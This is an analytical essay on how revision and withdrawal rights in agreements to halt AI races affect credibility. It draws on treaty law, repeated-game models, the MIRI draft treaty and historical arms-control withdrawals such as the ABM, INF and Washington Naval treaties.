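# Unilateral and joint revision rights in agreements to halt AI races

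## AI races, halt agreements and the two kinds of revision right

An AI race is a contest in which each developer or state speeds up its AI work because it fears falling behind the others, though all of them might prefer a slower pace. In a halt agreement, these rivals agree to stop or limit the development of more powerful AI. The agreement needs rules on who may change it and who may end it. If any state or company can leave as soon as leaving benefits it, its rivals have little reason to trust it and may never stop racing. But if nobody can change the terms, a limit that the negotiators set before an important discovery will stay in force even after it stops making sense.

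One argument tries to avoid the dilemma by distinguishing a single party's power to change its own obligations from the parties' joint power to change the agreement. On this view, a halt has to remove only the unilateral power, and the parties can keep the joint power without weakening their promises.

### Why no party slows down alone

Suppose two companies each believe that a slower pace would be safer. If one slows and the other doesn't, the danger falls only a little, because the other is still building the same kind of system. The company that slowed also loses customers, investors and influence over how the technology turns out. If both slow, either one can gain by quietly speeding up. Each company therefore keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and both move faster than they wanted.

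In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the companies that train the most capable models) signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

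A state that leads an AI race can slow down by itself only as far as its lead allows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their own companies only by as much as those companies lead Chinese ones (quoted in Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the lead were six months, for example, American companies could give up six months of progress between them before Chinese projects that had not slowed pulled ahead.

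All this assumes that the rivals want to slow down, which some observers doubt. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Conduct alone cannot show who is right, because a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals will behave much like one that does not want to. An agreement can help parties that would stop if the others stopped, but it offers little to a party that prefers to race, whatever the rules on revision.

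### Two neighbours and a covenant

A smaller case makes the basic terms easier to see. Two neighbours own houses on a hillside, and both value the light in their gardens. They sign a covenant, a binding promise attached to the land, that neither will build higher than two storeys. Neither can cancel it alone. Years later, both have growing families and want extra rooms more than the light, so they sign a release and each adds a third storey.

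The parties to the covenant are the neighbours, and the parties to a halt agreement are the states or companies it binds. A unilateral revision right lets a party change or end its own obligations without the others' consent. A joint revision right lets all the parties together change or end the agreement. The covenant contains a joint revision right but no unilateral one.

Credibility is the degree to which each party can count on the others to keep the agreement when they would gain by breaking it. The possibility of a release does not seem to damage the covenant's credibility. As long as one neighbour still wants the light, the other cannot lawfully build, and a neighbour who signs the release has chosen to give the light up. A unilateral right to revise the covenant probably would damage its credibility, because the neighbour who relied on the promise would have no say in whether it lasted.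 But revision rules govern only lawful changes, and a neighbour could build without a release. The covenant is therefore worth something only if the other neighbour will notice the construction and a court will order it removed. A halt agreement also needs inspection and penalties, however well its revision clauses are written.

The reversion point is what applies if the parties fail to agree on a change. Under the covenant, that is the two-storey limit, so a neighbour who wants to build higher must persuade the other. Suppose instead that the covenant lapses after ten years unless both neighbours renew it (a sunset clause). From the tenth year, the reversion point is unrestricted building. The neighbour who wants a third storey can refuse to renew and wait, so the one who wants the light must do the persuading. Both versions require both neighbours to sign any change, but they differ in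 who gains from a failure to agree, and that can decide who has the stronger bargaining position.

A change to a halt agreement can loosen it, allowing more AI development, or tighten it, allowing less. In the neighbours' case, permitting a third storey would be a loosening and cutting the limit to one would be a tightening. A rule that requires everyone's consent treats both kinds of change alike, although the consequences of missing a needed one may be quite different. Loosening too late delays some benefits of AI, while tightening too late may leave people exposed to a danger that the parties have already recognised.

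The covenant example leaves out a problem that a real halt agreement has, because it involves only two households. If a third family lived further down the slope, the new storeys might darken its garden too, but the two households could release the covenant without that family's signature.

### The default rules of treaty law

International law has default rules on who may change a treaty, which apply when the negotiators have not written their own. The main source of these rules is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. The Convention covers written agreements between states, so a pact among AI companies would instead fall under contract and competition law.

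Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties can therefore end a treaty jointly even if it has no termination clause or declares itself permanent.

Article 56 bars a party from leaving a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. For example, when North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would not be possible unless all the other parties consented.

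The rules for amendment are similar. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 adds rules for treaties with more than two parties. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, anyone proposing an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each of them may take part in the negotiation. The amendment then binds only the states that accept it. The old text continues to apply between a state that accepts the amendment and one that does not.

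This last rule makes it harder for a small group of states to loosen a halt agreement than to tighten it. Suppose three states have agreed on a maximum size for AI training runs, and two of them want to raise it. They can sign an amendment, but each still owes the third state the old limit, and any larger training run would breach that obligation. In practice, they need the third state's consent. It is easier for two states to begin tightening, because holding themselves to a lower limit breaks no promise to the third.

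The default rules come close to what the argument for joint revision recommends, because they let the parties do almost anything together but let one party do rather little alone. Negotiators often choose different rules. Arms control treaties commonly include a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave, usually after a notice period. A state that leaves without a legal right has broken the treaty, but its computers will keep running unless somebody imposes penalties for using them.

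### Where matters stood in early December 2026

No binding agreement to halt or slow AI development exists between states or between the leading companies. There are only public statements in favour of one and a channel for talks between the United States and China.

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of automated AI development deliberately. It did not ask for a halt. Its signatories wanted the option of buying time, which they wrote that the world did not yet have. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

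Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the essay's list of agreements that world leaders might sign, ranked by feasibility. Amodei thought the easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

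Of these proposals, only the speed limit fits the definition of a halt agreement, because a ban on biological weapons work or a testing rule could leave the race running at its present pace. Revision rights would also matter most for the speed limit. It has to be set before anyone knows what the next generation of systems can do, so there must be a way to correct it.

Rival executives answered within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. None of these replies is binding. Anthropic made the firmest commitment that week, promising to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees,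 and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said his company did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, though the pacing statements have since led to an antitrust suit.

China's state broadcaster CCTV reports in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that the United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold government talks about AI and first met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the talks regular. Washington calls them the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

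The governments announced the Dialogue in separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The arrangement does not commit either government to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

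The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This understanding limits how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build more powerful systems. Bessent said so himself and added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. In the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

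BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's account does not support this. It is unclear whether the Dialogue held a separate session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

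Outside observers disagree about the prospects for a deal. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded from the September summit that neither government intends to slow down and that the rest of the world has no part in the conversation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks a deal is possible if the United States is ready to threaten trade restrictions, but argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. If Salib is right, revision rights belong in the negotiation from the start, because a halt tends to preserve the countries' relative positions and the one in second place will want to know who can change the terms.

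### The MIRI draft agreement

No halt is in force, so the clauses that would govern one exist only in proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published the fullest draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would start with the United States and China, and other countries could join later. It would prohibit developing superintelligence, ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. Fundamental changes would require consensus in an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the two founding states, but any party could withdraw on its own after twelve months' notice.

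## Why binding each party against acting alone might be enough

If the argument for joint revision is right, the weak point in the MIRI draft's revision rules is each party's right to withdraw unilaterally. A two-party game shows why that might be true and which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### A race between two parties

Each year, two parties choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are illustrative and stand for everything a party cares about, including profit, security and the risk of catastrophe.

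| | Second party restrains | Second party races |
|---|---|---|
| First party restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First party races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets a higher payoff from racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 5 instead of 3 if the other party holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other party also races. Both parties therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

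The prospect of future years can change the calculation. Suppose each party restrains until the other races, and from then on races forever (a threat known as a grim trigger). Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives next year, so that a patient party has a δ close to 1. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A party that breaks the halt gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

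δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So two parties could keep the halt without any binding mechanism if each values next year at least half as much as this year. This is a special case of a result that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises their result as showing that repeated interaction can sustain cooperation when the players are patient enough and detect and punish deviations well enough.

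Relying on patience may work badly for AI, because a lead could bring lasting economic and military advantages that make the lone racer's prize far more than 5. If the prize is 20, the threshold rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19, or about 0.89. A party that values next year at 90 percent of this year would only just keep the halt. If its rival needed two years to notice a breach, the party would collect the prize twice before the punishment began, and the threshold would apply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. If the lead were permanent, the threat would fail at any level of patience, because the rival could never bring the winner's payoff back down to 1.

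Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study the same problem in a richer model. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, it can race unobserved and build a lasting lead. Whatever the length of the delay, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown when the danger of racing is low, and can sustain one when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain one only if the delay is below a critical length.

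Even without any delay, both a joint slowdown and an all-out race are stable in a middle range of danger. In one of their examples, the leading firm slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. Permanent racing is also stable in the simple game, whatever the discount factor.

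The case for binding the parties is that voluntary restraint depends on patience, quick detection and each party's guess about the other, all of which are harder to rely on when the prize is large. Leskelä argues more generally in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that without enforceable commitments, rivals keep losing resources to arms races and other preparations for conflict, even if no conflict comes.

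### What consent protects

Now suppose that some mechanism stops either party from racing alone, and that the agreement changes only if both consent. If they don't agree on a change, the halt continues, so each party compares any proposal with a reversion point of 3.

| Proposed change | Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an open race | 1, 1 | Both refuse |
| Safe joint development | 4, 4 | Both accept |
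| Uneven loosening | 5, 2 | The second party refuses unless the first compensates it |
| Permission for the first party to race alone | 5, 0 | The second party refuses, and the first cannot afford to compensate it |

In the uneven loosening, the first party gains 2 and the second loses 1. If the first pays the second any amount between 1 and 2, both are better off than under the halt, and a payment of 1.5 gives each 3.5. If the first party were allowed to race alone, it would also gain 2, but the second would lose 3, so no payment could leave both better off.

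With a prize of 20, however, the first party would gain 17 from racing alone and could easily compensate the second party for its loss of 3. The second party might then sell its consent. It would be wise to demand payment in advance, because a party that has won the race may have little reason to share the winnings as promised unless that promise is also binding.

If every party must consent to a revision, no lawful revision can leave a party with less than *h*, its payoff under the halt, because the party would refuse it. This holds for any payoffs and any number of parties. A unilateral revision right removes the guarantee. If the other party may leave at will, a party that restrains itself can get 0 in the year of the departure and 1 in each year after that.

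Joint revision can also make the halt more attractive to sign. If there is a 50% chance that joint development will be safe next year, a halt that the parties can revise has an expected payoff of 3.5 for that year, compared with 3 for a halt they can never revise.

The guarantee assumes that each party judges proposals correctly and consents freely. A party that consents to joint development because it wrongly believes the technology is safe may end up with much less than 3. The guarantee also doesn't protect people outside the agreement. Finally, *h* itself can fall if the existing limit turns out to be too loose, and a party may then keep everything the halt promised and still be in danger.

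### If the parties would rather race

If a shared race were worth 4 to each party instead of 1, both would vote to end the halt at the first opportunity. Requiring their consent would still protect them from each other, but it would not slow AI development.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game of this kind. In each round, two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each, while two who both develop it safely get only 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering a deadlock, and it poses no dilemma because the players are content with the result. But the danger builds up over the whole game. Two players who always choose safety finish with an expected total of 59 each. Two who never do would finish with 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they do not lose everything along the way. Racing is therefore the better joint choice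 until the chance of losing everything passes about 13 percent. Two governments that put that chance at 5 percent would both consent to a race, and two that put it at 20 percent would both refuse.

Other analysts think that states that understood the danger would not want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks mutual restraint above even a successful lone race, which makes the situation what game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the two-party game, this lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2, so a party would race only if it feared that the other would. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a similar view and concludes that verification might be enough, since it reassures the parties without changing what they gain or lose. With these payoffs, a right to leave unilaterally would do less damage, because parties would want to use it only out of fear.

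Binding matters most between these extremes, when a party prefers the halt to a shared race but would most like to race alone. Whether the United States and China are in that position depends largely on how dangerous their leaders believe advanced AI to be. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, discusses talks between them under the heading "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust". The heading is about right for the decision to sign, though each side would still need evidence that the other was complying.

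The parties' preferences can also change after they sign. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a permanent slowdown only if each of them would prefer it to a race at every later level of capability. A voluntary halt could therefore begin well and then collapse because the prize grows as the technology improves. Under a consent rule, both parties must prefer the halt when they sign it, but afterwards it remains in force as long as one of them still does. A party that wanted to end the agreement would have a strong motive to cheat, so the halt would depend heavily on whatever holds that party to its promise.

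### Prevention and punishment

Parties that can jointly waive a limit can also jointly waive the penalty for breaking it, which weakens the penalty as a deterrent. Economists call this the renegotiation problem. Suppose the penalty for racing alone is a permanent race in which each party gets 1 a year. This hurts the victim as much as the violator, so both would rather forgive the breach and return to 3 each, and their joint revision right lets them do so. A party that expects forgiveness will race, because it then gets 5 this year and 3 in every later year, instead of 3 every year.

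A penalty can survive renegotiation if the victim profits from it. For example, the violator might have to hold back for a year while the victim races, which would give the victim 5 and no reason to forgive. The violator would get 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so the penalty deters any party with a discount factor of at least two-thirds. But this remedy allows the development that the halt is meant to stop. A transfer of money or chips to the victim would be safer, provided someone could force the violator to hand them over.

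A threat to race is harder to believe the more dangerous the race would be, even without a bargain between the parties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which each can respond to the other's secret progress by restarting its own programme. In one version, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for three years of joint restraint. The leading country would therefore rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race easier to survive.

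Prevention avoids these difficulties because it takes away the opportunity to race alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full text of the MIRI draft with a commentary, contains several such measures. Countries must keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. A smaller group would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. Any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it can start. A joint waiver does not weaken this safeguard, because the inspectors can approve a run that both countries want, but neither country can start one without the other's approval.

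But a state controls its own territory and could expel the inspectors, so the draft requires a departing country to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them under the remaining countries' supervision. A country determined to race might refuse, leaving the others with sanctions, sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options they left out of the draft, including "mutual killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters.

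Imperfect safeguards can still discourage a calculating party. Suppose they stop an attempt to race alone with probability *q*, and a failed attempt leads to a shared race worth 1. The attempt's expected payoff is 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, which is no better than 3 once *q* reaches 0.5. If the prize for racing alone is 20 instead of 5, *q* must reach 17/19. These thresholds are the same as those for the discount factor because in both cases the party weighs the prize against a fall to 1.

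Gan's main example has payoffs of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1 for a shared race. By the same formula, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout. But at that level, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If a single success could be irreversible, it would be reckless to settle for a detection rate that only removes the average gain from cheating. Leaders miscalculate, and some may value a successful breakout more than their rivals suppose. A halt on superintelligence needs to meet the much higher standard of having safeguards that would probably stop an attempt.

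### Stockpiling before a reopening

The consent rule protects a party when the others propose a change, but it does not control what the parties do while they wait for one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. Gan describes the plan as a pause that begins in 2035 and ends with a restart five years later. If the two countries know the restart date, they have five years to prepare for it.

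Suppose the halt is worth 3 to each party, they expect to agree on joint development worth 4 each, and either can first spend 0.5 on extra chips. If only one does so, it captures more of the benefit and gets 4.8, or 4.3 after paying for the chips, which is better than 4. The other gets 3.2 and still consents, because that is better than the 3 it has under the halt. If a party's rival stockpiles, the party gets 3.5 by doing the same and 3.2 by not. Both therefore stockpile, end up equal and finish with 3.5, so each gains 0.5 from reopening instead of 1.

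A larger problem than the wasted money is that chips that would help a country after a joint reopening would also help it break out before one. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it starts cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two years of full compliance. Neither country's AI has improved by then, but the follower has far more computing power for a secret programme. Each country must therefore spend more on monitoring to catch a breach in time, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, this happens after about 11 months. Gan treats this growth as given, but a party that expected a reopening would have a reason to speed it up.

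The MIRI draft addresses stockpiling by letting its Executive Council limit the number of AI chips the world produces each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. Scher and colleagues designed the limit to guard against a country building up capacity, withdrawing from the treaty and then racing, but it would work equally well against competition before a joint reopening. In the example, a cap that stopped both parties from buying extra chips would restore the full 4 each. The draft also bans research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs, which closes off another way to gain an advantage.

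The provision is weak because it says only that the Council "may" cap production. The Council decides by consensus, so there is no cap until both founding states want one, and a country that expects to win a stockpiling contest can withhold its vote. By contrast, the same article of the draft forbids any transfer of chip-making equipment that the Council has not approved by consensus, so a failure to agree leaves that restriction in place. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because chips wear out within a few years, while a factory can go on producing them for much longer. That reasoning seems sound, but it also supports writing an initial production cap into the treaty, so that a country would need its rival's consent to remove it. The cap would also have to fix each country's share, because a limit on total production would still let one of them buy most of the output.

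Talent is harder to limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The draft bans the most dangerous research and allows the treaty's technical body to interview researchers and monitor where they work. This might reveal a secret project, but it would not stop a country from keeping its best researchers together on permitted work, such as medical AI, and moving them back on the day the halt ended. A rule against that would restrict where people may work, which would be hard to justify for researchers who had done nothing wrong.

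### Whether the parties should also bind themselves jointly

If the prospect of revision makes parties behave badly beforehand, they might do better to give up the joint revision right as well. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, made this case for ordinary contracts. Lawyers had usually thought of a contract as a way for each party to commit itself to the other. Jolls argued that two parties may also gain by committing themselves together to the original terms, even if both will later want to change them. She proposed that the law let at least sophisticated parties write contracts they cannot modify.

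Her argument applies to the stockpiling example. A halt that nobody could reopen gives each party a payoff of 3 and no reason to buy extra chips for a reopening. The revisable halt still looks better, at 3.5 each after the contest. But suppose the stockpiles also create a risk that the halt will collapse into a shared race, which would leave each party with 0.5 after paying for its chips. If that risk exceeds one in six, the revisable halt's expected payoff falls below 3, and the parties would have done better with an irrevocable one. Jolls's proposal would also solve the renegotiation problem, since a penalty that nobody can waive still deters violations even if it hurts both sides.

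Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, replied that such clauses can do harm even when well-informed parties choose them. In his model, a company hires a contractor for two successive projects and cannot observe how carefully the contractor works. Suppose each success is worth 10 to the company, and careful work on a project costs the contractor 1 and raises its chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. To get careful work on both projects, the company must pay a bonus of 2.5 for each success. It can save money by threatening to pay no bonus on the second project if the first fails, because the contractor then has more to lose from an early failure.

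After an early failure, both sides would prefer to restore the bonus, because the company would expect to make 6 from the second project instead of 4 and the contractor would gain 1. If the law holds them to the threat, the clause the company wrote raises its expected profit from the two projects from 12 to 12.4, but lowers the contractor's gain from 2 to 1 and their combined gain from 14 to 13.4. A leading AI power that could dictate an unchangeable halt might similarly use it to increase its own gain while reducing the combined gain.

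The more familiar reply comes from economists who study incomplete contracts, which leave some cases uncovered because nobody can foresee them all. A simple agreement may fit badly once circumstances change, and renegotiation lets the parties repair it. Schmitz accepts this but observes that it does not explain why courts should refuse to enforce a ban on renegotiation, since parties who know their contract is incomplete would have no reason to include a ban. This observation is useful for a halt agreement, because the question there is what the parties should choose to write.

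The incomplete-contracts view fits a halt better. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If their research ban failed to slow that trend, then three years after the treaty was signed, a training run at the permitted limit could achieve what had required 27 times as much computing power at signing. The halt would have become much looser without any change to its text. If the limit could not be changed, the parties could not correct this, or adopt a safe form of development that they all wanted.

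Jolls's argument is stronger for a few terms. The parties can foresee fairly well that a chip cap will become inconvenient shortly before a reopening, and that a victim will be tempted to forgive a breach. They might reasonably want to make the cap and the penalties much harder to change than the training limits. But it is hard to make such a promise binding. Schmitz describes a proposal to let private parties register an unchangeable contract with a court, which would then refuse to enforce any later modification. Present law does not allow this, and Schmitz quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo on the principle behind it: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." States have no such court, and under the Vienna Convention's default rules a clause declaring the chip cap permanent would add little by itself, because the states that wrote it could repeal the clause and the cap together.

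## What happens when a party may leave alone

A state that wants to escape a treaty limit can usually do so without persuading the other parties to repeal it. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) found that, in a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, the average one contains a withdrawal clause. The argument for joint revision rests on the premise that such clauses are the main threat to a halt. The history of these clauses partly supports that premise, although states have also escaped their obligations without formally leaving.

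### The parts of a withdrawal clause

A withdrawal clause in an arms control treaty normally sets a ground for leaving and a notice period. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles, let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing side had to describe those events, but nobody could overrule its judgement. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found that most arms control agreements let the departing state decide whether the ground has been met. Requiring a ground therefore makes a state explain its withdrawal but does little to prevent it.

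The state must keep obeying the treaty during the notice period, which gives the others time to negotiate or prepare. A few treaties add further conditions. The table compares six treaties with two drafts for AI, the MIRI draft and an earlier one from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023).

| Agreement | Must a departing state give reasons? | Notice | Further condition or effect |
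|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No | 2 years | The treaty ends for every party |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | 3 months | The state must also notify the UN Security Council |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | 6 months | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Yes | 6 months | None |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | 3 months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Yes | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the war ends |
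| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Yes | 6 months | None |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | No | 12 months | The state gives up large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

Governments insist on these clauses partly because they do not want other countries to decide a question of national survival for them. They also want a way out if other members leave or conditions change, which *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes as insurance. A country that believed its rival was secretly breaking a halt would not want to stay bound while diplomats argued about the evidence.

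A country outside the agreement could also catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines one that acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. Finke proposes four months' notice because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built such a facility, but would drop the clause if no outsider could catch up.

An easy exit can make a treaty more attractive to join but less useful once it is in force. Helfer explains that states will accept deeper commitments if they know they can escape a bad bargain, but they invest less in complying if they expect their partners to leave. A country that expected a halt to collapse within three years would be reluctant to close its chip factories or let its best research teams disperse.

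A state could still leave an agreement that had no withdrawal clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause, and returned the following year. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) also points to a rule in the Vienna Convention that allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, though lawyers disagree about how far it applies in practice. A government could easily argue that a breakthrough in AI was such a change. A withdrawal clause at least gives a state a procedure for leaving openly, and the other parties get a warning if the state follows it.

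### How notice changes the incentive to leave

In the two-party game, a party that abandons the halt without warning races alone for a year and gets a payoff of 5. If it must give notice and observes the halt until the notice expires, its rival can be ready to race on the same day. Each then gets 1, compared with 3 under the halt, so two evenly matched parties have no reason to leave lawfully. A unilateral right to leave therefore does much less damage when the notice period gives the other side enough time to prepare and the departing party observes the halt until that period ends.

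Requiring both parties to sign any change fails to protect one of them if the other expects to win an open race and can leave alone. Suppose such a race would be worth 4 to the first party and 0.5 to the second. The first party now prefers leaving to staying, and can also threaten to leave to get better terms. While the halt was secure, the second party refused the uneven loosening that would give the first party 5 and the second 2, unless the first paid compensation. Once the first can end the halt alone, the second compares the 2 it would get with 0.5 instead of 3, and accepts without compensation.

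States have used the threat of withdrawal to seek changes to an agreement. According to Helfer, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel to change the rules on airlines' liability. It got what it wanted and cancelled the notice before the withdrawal took effect.

### Four departures

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of five powers. It allowed Japan three tons for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Any of the five could end the treaty on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan wanted equality and gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty lapsed for all five powers on the earliest possible date. During the notice period, Japan's navy worked on designs for the Yamato class, the heaviest battleships ever built, and it laid down the first in November 1937.

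Japan's exit is a warning for any halt that fixes the parties' relative positions, because the party in second place may wait for the first lawful opportunity to leave. It also shows that a long notice period gives the departing state as much time to prepare as it gives the others. If one member left a treaty with many members, the rest could in theory continue without it, but a halt between the United States and China could hardly survive either one leaving, since neither would hold back for long while the other raced.

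North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, first to bargain and then to leave. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. After that deal broke down, it announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many other parties do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but this dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

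The United States followed the ABM Treaty's procedure more closely. It gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered efforts to defend the country against terrorists and "rogue" states, which were not parties to it. This was the outsider problem, although the United States had also wanted missile defences for other reasons. It began building silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska on 15 June. Russia had responded to the withdrawal on 14 June by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate agreement to reduce nuclear weapons.

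The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations, so the notice period did not restrain it. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

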